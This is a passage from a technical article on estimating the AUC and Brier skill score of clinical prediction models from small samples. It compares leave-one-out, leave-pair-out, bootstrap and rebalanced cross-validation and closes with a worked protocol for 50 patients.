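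The Brier score rises only from 0.205 to 0.213. With 35% as the reference throughout, the results are as follows.

| | True AUC | Leave-one-out AUC | True BSS | Leave-one-out BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's model | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Published rule | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The hospital should keep its own model, and the leave-one-out skill score supports that decision. Using the leave-one-out AUC, the hospital would discard its model as worse than a coin toss and adopt the published rule. The true skill score and true AUC agree, so the leave-one-out results don't reflect a real conflict between ranking and calibration, though an analyst might think they do.

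The effect on the AUC is severe in this example because a model with two groups produces so many ties. With a continuous measurement instead of two groups, fewer pairs would be close enough for the shift to reverse them. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the hospital model's leave-one-out AUC would still be 0.44, although its leave-one-out skill would be 0.095, close to the true value.

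## Ways of estimating both scores from a small sample

Leave-one-out cross-validation suits the Brier score but not the AUC, so an analyst who wants both needs another method for the AUC. Most of the alternatives require more model fits, but that seldom matters when the sample is small and the model takes milliseconds to fit. Some of them improve the estimate of the AUC but worsen the estimate of the Brier score, which is a more serious problem.

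### Leave-pair-out cross-validation

Leave-pair-out cross-validation compares one event with one non-event at a time, as the AUC does.

1. Hold out one event and one non-event.
2. Fit the model to the other $n-2$ cases.
3. Forecast both held-out cases with this model. Score 1 if the event has the higher forecast, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same for every other pair of an event and a non-event, and average the scores.

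Leave-pair-out cross-validation leaves out one event and one non-event at a time and forecasts both with a model fitted to the remaining cases. Because both forecasts come from the same model, the shift in the base rate that lowers the leave-one-out AUC can't change their order. With 5 events in 20 cases, the base-rate forecast is 4/18 for both members of every pair. Every pair is therefore a tie, and the estimated AUC is 0.5, the correct value for a forecast that is the same for every case.

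Leave-pair-out cross-validation also gives the correct AUC of 0.66 for the hospital that forecasts complications from a blood test. Leave-one-out lowered it to 0.44 by ranking every event below every non-event with the same test result. When the analyst instead holds out one event and one non-event with a high result, 24 of the remaining 48 patients with that result had the complication, so both forecasts are 50% and the pair is tied.

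With $k$ events among $n$ cases, the method takes $k(n-k)$ fits. Geroldinger and colleagues give the example of 50 events in 100 cases, which takes 2,500 fits, compared with 100 for leave-one-out. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* mentions efficient algorithms for least-squares models with a ridge-type penalty.

Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, devised leave-pair-out cross-validation for medical studies, then found that machine-learning researchers had already described it. They tested it by cutting two large medical data sets into many small ones. They fitted a logistic regression to each small set and used the rest of the large set to measure the model's true AUC.

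| Outcome | Small data sets | Events in each | Non-events in each | Mean AUC on the fitting data | Mean true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome | 50 | 15 or 16 | 66 or 67 | 0.915 | 0.886 |
| Emergency cesarean | 150 | 25 or 26 | 102 or 103 | 0.741 | 0.681 |

Leave-one-out estimates were systematically too low for both outcomes. Leave-pair-out showed no significant bias for either, and its typical error was similar to that of repeated ten-fold cross-validation and the bootstrap.

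### A ROC curve from a tournament

Leave-pair-out gives an AUC but no ROC curve, because a curve needs a single ranking of all the cases and each case gets many forecasts from different models. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues produce a ranking in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) by treating the comparisons as matches in a round-robin tournament. They hold out every possible pair, including pairs with the same outcome, and the case with the higher forecast wins. Each case's score is its number of wins, with half a win for a tie. They then draw the ROC curve using these scores as forecasts.

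A tournament of $n$ cases requires $n(n-1)/2$ model fits, or 1,225 for 50 cases. The tournament scores only rank the cases, so they can't be used to calculate the Brier score.

The results can be inconsistent, with case A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, because each match uses a slightly different model. Many such circles mean the model changes a lot when one or two cases change. Montoya Perez and colleagues measure this inconsistency with a coefficient that is 1 if there are no circles and 0 if there are as many as possible. With 30 cases, the coefficient averages 0.1 for a method that ignores its data and makes random forecasts. It was above 0.96 in most of their experiments with ridge regression.

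The simulated samples had 30 cases each, 10% to 50% of which were events. When the predictors were pure noise, tournament and ordinary leave-pair-out cross-validation both gave nearly unbiased AUC estimates for ridge regression. For a nearest-neighbor method, the tournament AUC was slightly too low, though much less so than the leave-one-out AUC. When the predictors carried information, all the estimates were a little low, because each temporary model was trained on fewer cases than the final one.

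They also drew 617 samples of 30 points from prostate scans and tried to tell cancerous from healthy tissue. With ridge regression, the leave-one-out estimate was again far too low. The other two methods were almost unbiased unless one outcome was rare. The researchers advise checking that the tournament AUC is close to the ordinary leave-pair-out AUC before using the curve.

### Repeated k-fold cross-validation

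Repeated k-fold cross-validation, with the AUC computed within each fold and then averaged, is simpler and often takes less computation. Five folds and 40 repetitions require 200 model fits, regardless of the number of cases.

Ten-fold cross-validation needs to be repeated because its results vary with the random splits. Smith and colleagues analyzed the same small data set 50 times with each method. For the cesarean data, a single round of ten-fold cross-validation gave AUCs from 0.594 to 0.773, a range that runs from nearly useless to fairly good. Averaging 20 rounds narrowed the range to 0.669–0.707. Leave-pair-out has no random splits, so it gives the same answer every time.

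Stratifying the folds gives each one both outcomes if there are enough events, but pooling forecasts from different folds is still unsafe unless the events divide equally among them. Austin and colleagues tested pooled forecasts for random data in stratified folds of five cases. When 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the cases were events, each fold could have exactly that share, and the AUC averaged 0.50. When 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were events, an exact split was impossible, and every AUC was below 0.45.

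Ten folds leave more cases for fitting than five, but they need at least ten events.

### Two bootstrap methods

The bootstrap methods start from the apparent AUC, which is the AUC on the data used to fit the model, and estimate how much of it is due to overfitting. The enhanced bootstrap, which the statistician Frank Harrell popularized, works as follows.

1. Draw $n$ cases at random from the sample with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all.
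2. Fit the model to this resample.
3. Compute the model's AUC on the resample and on the original sample, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Repeat this about 200 times and average the differences, which gives an estimate of the optimism.
5. Subtract the optimism from the apparent AUC.

Suppose the apparent AUC is 0.80, and the resampled models average 0.84 on their own resamples and 0.76 on the original sample. The optimism is 0.08, so the corrected AUC is 0.72.

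In *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (2021), Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues applied the method to data on 2,188 heart-attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with 17 predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.832, and one with eight had 0.819. Correction lowered these to 0.811 and 0.810, so nearly all of the larger model's apparent advantage came from overfitting.

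The bootstrap correction is often too small when events are few. A resample contains about 63% of the original cases on average, so the original sample is not an independent test of a model fitted to the resample. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, the enhanced bootstrap tended to overestimate the AUC when there were five or fewer events per predictor, especially for models that discriminated poorly. But its estimates varied less than those of cross-validation, and with two events per predictor its mean squared error was generally lower.

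The .632+ bootstrap tests each resampled model only on the cases missing from its resample. Let $A_{\text{out}}$ be the average AUC from these tests and $A_{\text{app}}$ the apparent AUC. The first tends to be too low and the second too high, so the method combines them:

$$AUC_{.632+}=(1-w)A_{\text{app}}+wA_{\text{out}},$$

$$w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368R},\qquad R=\frac{A_{\text{app}}-A_{\text{out}}}{A_{\text{app}}-0.5}.$$

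$R$ measures overfitting. It is 0 if the model does as well on the left-out cases as on the cases used to fit it, and 1 if its apparent discrimination disappears. As $R$ rises, the weight on $A_{\text{out}}$ grows from 0.632 to 1. If $A_{\text{out}}$ is below 0.5, the method first replaces it with 0.5. The result is a weighted average of $A_{\text{out}}$ and the apparent AUC, so it can fall below 0.5 only if the apparent AUC does.

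This makes the method look more accurate than it is when the predictors are useless. Suppose that the apparent AUC of a worthless model is 0.68. If $A_{\text{out}}$ is 0.45, the estimate is exactly 0.50, which is correct. If it is 0.55, the estimate is 0.57. The estimate can err only upwards, which halves the chance of an error but makes the average estimate too high. Geroldinger and colleagues found that the .632+ estimate had larger errors when the predictors had stronger effects, while every other method became more accurate. They also point out that an analyst could get the same benefit with any method by reporting every AUC below 0.5 as 0.5, but that this would hide information.

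In nearly all their scenarios, one of the two bootstraps had the smallest total error for the AUC, but the differences among the two bootstraps, leave-pair-out and repeated five-fold were too small for them to recommend only one. Iba and colleagues found that all the bootstrap methods were biased in small samples, and that the direction of the bias depended on the setting. The .632+ method did relatively well except with shrinkage models, which most analysts would choose for a small sample.

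Resampling can also cause problems when fitting the model. A sample is separated if some combination of the predictors perfectly splits the events from the non-events, and ordinary logistic regression then produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. In Geroldinger and colleagues' scenario with 50 cases, a base rate of 25% and strong effects, 18% of the data sets were separated, compared with more than a third of the bootstrap resamples.

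### Rebalanced leave-one-out

Another approach keeps leave-one-out but prevents the base rate from shifting. After holding out a case, the analyst also drops one randomly chosen case with the opposite outcome from the fitting set. With 5 events in 20 cases, every model is then fitted to 4 events and 14 non-events. The method takes only $n$ fits. Parker and colleagues proposed it in 2007 as balanced leave-one-out, and Austin and colleagues developed it further as rebalanced leave-one-out.

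Rebalancing works well for penalized logistic regression on random data. Austin and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.50 across a wide range of penalties, including strong ones. Rebalancing also raised the median AUC on their 49 public data sets from 0.74 to 0.81, but the true AUCs for those data sets are unknown, so the simulations are the main evidence that the higher estimates are more accurate.

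In the forum thread *Recent paper*, Vehtari describes leaving out two cases as the traditional way to balance the data and calls the new approach "fine, too". But the hospital example shows that the two methods are not equivalent. If the analyst holds out an event with a high blood-test result and drops a random non-event, the dropped patient has a low result in 40 of 65 cases, and the forecast for the high group is still 24/49, or 49.0%. When the held-out patient is a non-event with a high result, the forecast is either 50% or 51.0%. In such a pair, the event never ranks above the non-event, and they tie only about a quarter of the time. Over all pairs, the average AUC is 0.49, much closer to the 0.44 from ordinary leave-one-out than to the true 0.66.

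Rebalancing keeps the overall base rate constant, but this model forecasts a separate rate for each group, and those rates still shift. Parker and colleagues warned that hidden subgroups could cause this kind of bias. The bias is unusually large here because the model has only two groups, so many forecasts are tied. But the model is just a logistic regression with one yes-or-no predictor, so the problem can occur with ordinary models.

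The result of rebalancing also depends on which cases the analyst happens to drop. Austin and colleagues mention a version that removes this randomness by fitting a model for every possible choice, but it needs the same $k(n-k)$ fits as leave-pair-out. If the analyst averages each case's forecasts over these fits, the hospital's AUC is 0.44 again. The same fits would give the correct 0.66 if the analyst compared the two held-out cases within each fit.

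### Rescaling the forecasts afterwards

Another option is to leave the fitting sets unchanged and rescale the forecasts, for instance by subtracting each temporary model's average forecast for its own fitting data. This worked for logistic regression, but Austin and colleagues found that it inflated the AUC of a model that uses the outcome of the most similar case as its forecast.

This nearest-neighbor model can forecast only 0 or 1. With 5 events in 20 cases and useless predictors, most forecasts are 0, so most pairs of an event and a non-event are tied. The average forecast for the fitting data equals its base rate, because each case's nearest neighbor in that set is itself. Subtracting this average changes a forecast of 0 to $0-4/19=-0.21$ for a held-out event and $0-5/19=-0.26$ for a held-out non-event. Forecasts of 1 become 0.79 and 0.74. The event now ranks higher in both kinds of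 tie.

If each case's nearest neighbor is effectively a random draw from the other 19, the AUC is about 0.47 before rescaling and 0.79 after it. The model is still worthless, but subtracting the base rate makes the ranking depend on the held-out outcome, because that outcome determines the base rate of the other cases. Austin and colleagues' simulations gave values above 0.8 when one outcome was much more common than the other. Rescaling is always risky because it is hard to be sure that a given model has no such tied or nearly tied forecasts.

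### Repairs for the AUC can harm the Brier score

When scored with the Brier score, the base-rate forecast is a counterexample to Austin and colleagues' claim that dropping cases from the fitting set poses no risk of inflated results. The figures that follow come from a direct calculation, not a published study, and are for samples of 20 cases from a population with a base rate of 25%.

With $k$ events in the sample, rebalancing makes every forecast equal to $(k-1)/(n-2)$. The Brier score is then

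$$q(1-q)+\frac{(1-2q)^2}{(n-2)^2},\qquad q=\frac kn.$$

The rebalanced estimate averages about 0.179 over many samples. The true value, which is the average score on new cases when the base rate is estimated from 20 cases, is 0.197, and ordinary leave-one-out also averages 0.197. Even forecasting the population's base rate would score 0.1875, so the rebalanced estimate is better than any constant forecast could achieve.

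Rebalancing fails for the Brier score because the analyst must use the held-out outcome to decide which case to drop. Leaving a case out shifts the base rate of the remaining cases. This shift harms the AUC, but it also corrects the Brier score for the influence of each case's own outcome, and rebalancing removes both effects.

Each pair in leave-pair-out contains one event and one non-event, so a plain average of the squared errors gives events half the weight, although they make up only a quarter of the cases. Geroldinger and colleagues therefore did not use leave-pair-out for the Brier score, but suggested that suitable weights might solve the problem. Giving events a weight of $q$ and non-events a weight of $1-q$ removes most of the error. Some remains because the fitting sets contain the same numbers of events and non-events as in rebalanced leave-one-out, so the base-rate forecast again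 scores 0.179.

| Method | AUC of the base-rate forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | 0.197 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.197 |
| Rebalanced leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0.179 |
| Leave-pair-out, plain average | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Leave-pair-out, reweighted | 0.5 | 0.179 |
| Stratified five-fold | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Enhanced bootstrap | 0.5 | 0.196 |

For stratified five-fold cross-validation, the AUC is calculated within each fold and then averaged. The Brier score is too low because stratification, like rebalancing, keeps each fitting set's base rate close to the full sample's. In *Preventing Dataset Shift During Cross-Validation*, Angelike and Papenberg (2025) report that making folds alike in both outcomes and predictors reduced the bias of estimated errors for linear regression, though less so when the predictors were strong. Part of this reduction may come from two biases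 offsetting each other, since small fitting sets make the estimated errors too large and balanced folds make them smaller.

The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. With 50 cases and the same base rate, the rebalanced Brier score averages 0.184, while the true value is 0.191. Analysts can avoid most of the bias in the skill score by treating the reference forecast the same way as the model. In a sample with 5 events among 20 cases, comparing the rebalanced Brier score with the ordinary leave-one-out reference would give the base-rate forecast a skill of 0.09, whereas rebalancing the reference too would give it a skill of 0.

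The enhanced bootstrap is the only method in the table that gets both scores about right, but it does less well with real models. Geroldinger and colleagues found that it made the Brier score of ridge regression look too poor, especially when the predictors had little or no effect. Smith and colleagues found that its AUC estimates were too high when there were few events per predictor. The two scores don't have to come from the same procedure, and it is safer to use leave-one-out for the Brier score and leave-pair-out for the AUC.

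### How uncertain the estimates are

An unbiased estimate from 50 cases can still be far from the true value, and cross-validation makes the random error hard to measure. Each case used for testing in one fold helps fit the models in the others, so the results from different folds are correlated. The usual tests assume they are independent.

Researchers mostly ignore the dependence between cross-validation folds. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed 210 studies from leading journals that had compared models by cross-validation and described their tests clearly. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that treats the folds as independent. The share was about the same regardless of the journal's prestige or its rules on sharing data and code.

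In one study, researchers made two copies of each data set and independently scrambled the same share of the outcomes in each copy. Models fitted to the two copies are equally good on average, so a valid test at the 5% level should find a difference at most 5% of the time. Across 420 such scenarios, the paired t-test found one about 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time with 30 rounds. More rounds make the estimate more stable, but the t-test treats each new fold as independent evidence, even though the cases are the same. DeLong's test for comparing AUCs, which is valid for models tested on a fixed set of new cases, had similar error rates when applied to cross-validated forecasts from one of the data sets.

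Zeng and colleagues stress that a large difference may remain significant in a valid test, so these results do not mean that 97% of the studies reached false conclusions.

For small samples, they consider the corrected resampled t-test a reasonable choice. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the differences between two models' scores over all $J$ folds, counting every repetition. The ordinary test uses a standard error of $s/\sqrt J$, and the corrected test uses

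$$s\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{fit}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{fit}}$ are the numbers of cases in the test fold and the fitting set. The second term does not shrink as repetitions increase. With five folds and 40 repetitions, $J$ is 200 and the ratio is 1/4. Suppose that one model's Brier score is 0.006 better on average and $s$ is 0.03. The ordinary standard error is 0.002, which makes the difference look highly significant. The corrected one is 0.015, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

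The correction assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of cases in each test fold, which is a rough guess. In one set of simulations, the test produced significantly too many false positives in 19% of scenarios with repeated five-fold cross-validation and 44% with repeated ten-fold, so five folds are preferable. Zeng and colleagues' own test, SHARP, splits the data randomly into two halves and cross-validates within each to estimate the correlation. It controlled errors better, but with 50 cases each half would have only 25.

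Confidence intervals for a single model's cross-validated AUC are also an unsolved problem, which Montoya Perez and colleagues left for future work. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) describes a leave-pair-out bootstrap that may help. For each pair of an event and a non-event, it compares the two cases' forecasts from every model trained on a bootstrap resample that contains neither case, then averages the results. About 13% of resamples omit both cases, so 1,000 resamples provide about 130 models for each pair. Averaging makes the estimate change smoothly with the weight of any single case, which a standard method of estimating variance requires.

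### A protocol for 50 cases

Suppose that 12 of 50 patients had a complication, and a researcher wants to forecast it with a ridge logistic regression on two measurements.

1. **Fix the plan before looking at any scores.** The researcher chooses the two measurements from earlier studies and decides how to set the penalty, for instance by the information criterion that Geroldinger and colleagues used. The leave-one-out AUC would be a poor guide, because it favors weak penalties. Whatever the method, every fit below must choose the penalty afresh from its own fitting set.

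2. **Fit the final model to all 50 patients.** This is the model that people will use. The remaining steps only estimate how good it is.

3. **Estimate the Brier score by ordinary leave-one-out.** This takes 50 fits. Suppose the mean squared error of the held-out forecasts is 0.171.

4. **Compute the skill score with the leave-one-out base rate as the reference.** The reference forecast scores $(50/49)^2\times0.24\times0.76=0.190$, so the skill is $1-0.171/0.190=0.10$. If a reliable long-run complication rate is available, the researcher should also report the skill against that.

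5. **Estimate the AUC by leave-pair-out.** This takes $12\times38=456$ fits. Suppose the result is 0.72. If the model were slow to fit, 40 rounds of stratified five-fold cross-validation, with the AUC averaged within folds, would take 200 fits. A ROC curve would require the 1,225 fits of a tournament.

6. **Test the code on forecasts that should fail.** Replacing the model with the base-rate forecast must give a skill of exactly 0 and an AUC of exactly 0.5. The researcher should then shuffle the outcomes many times and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the real model, a check that Parker and colleagues recommend for finding leftover bias. The AUC should average 0.5 and the skill slightly below 0.

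7. **Attach rough intervals.** Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the AUC a standard error of 0.09, and the log-odds method gives a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.86. For the skill score, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the reference's for each patient. If these 50 differences have a standard deviation of 0.11, their mean of 0.019 has a standard error of 0.016, and the interval for the skill runs from about −0.06 to 0.26. Both calculations treat the held-out forecasts as if they came from one finished model, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

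8. **Compare rival models on the same folds.** The corrected resampled t-test, with repeated five-fold cross-validation, works for either score. Zeng and colleagues ask authors to state the number of folds and repetitions, the exact test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how many differences went into it.

The researcher can then report the following.

| Score | Estimate | Rough 95% interval | Method |
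|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.171 | | Leave-one-out, 50 fits |
| Brier skill score | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 | Same forecasts, against the leave-one-out base rate |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.86 | Leave-pair-out, 456 fits |

The model probably ranks patients better than chance, but 50 patients are too few to show that its probabilities are better than the base rate.
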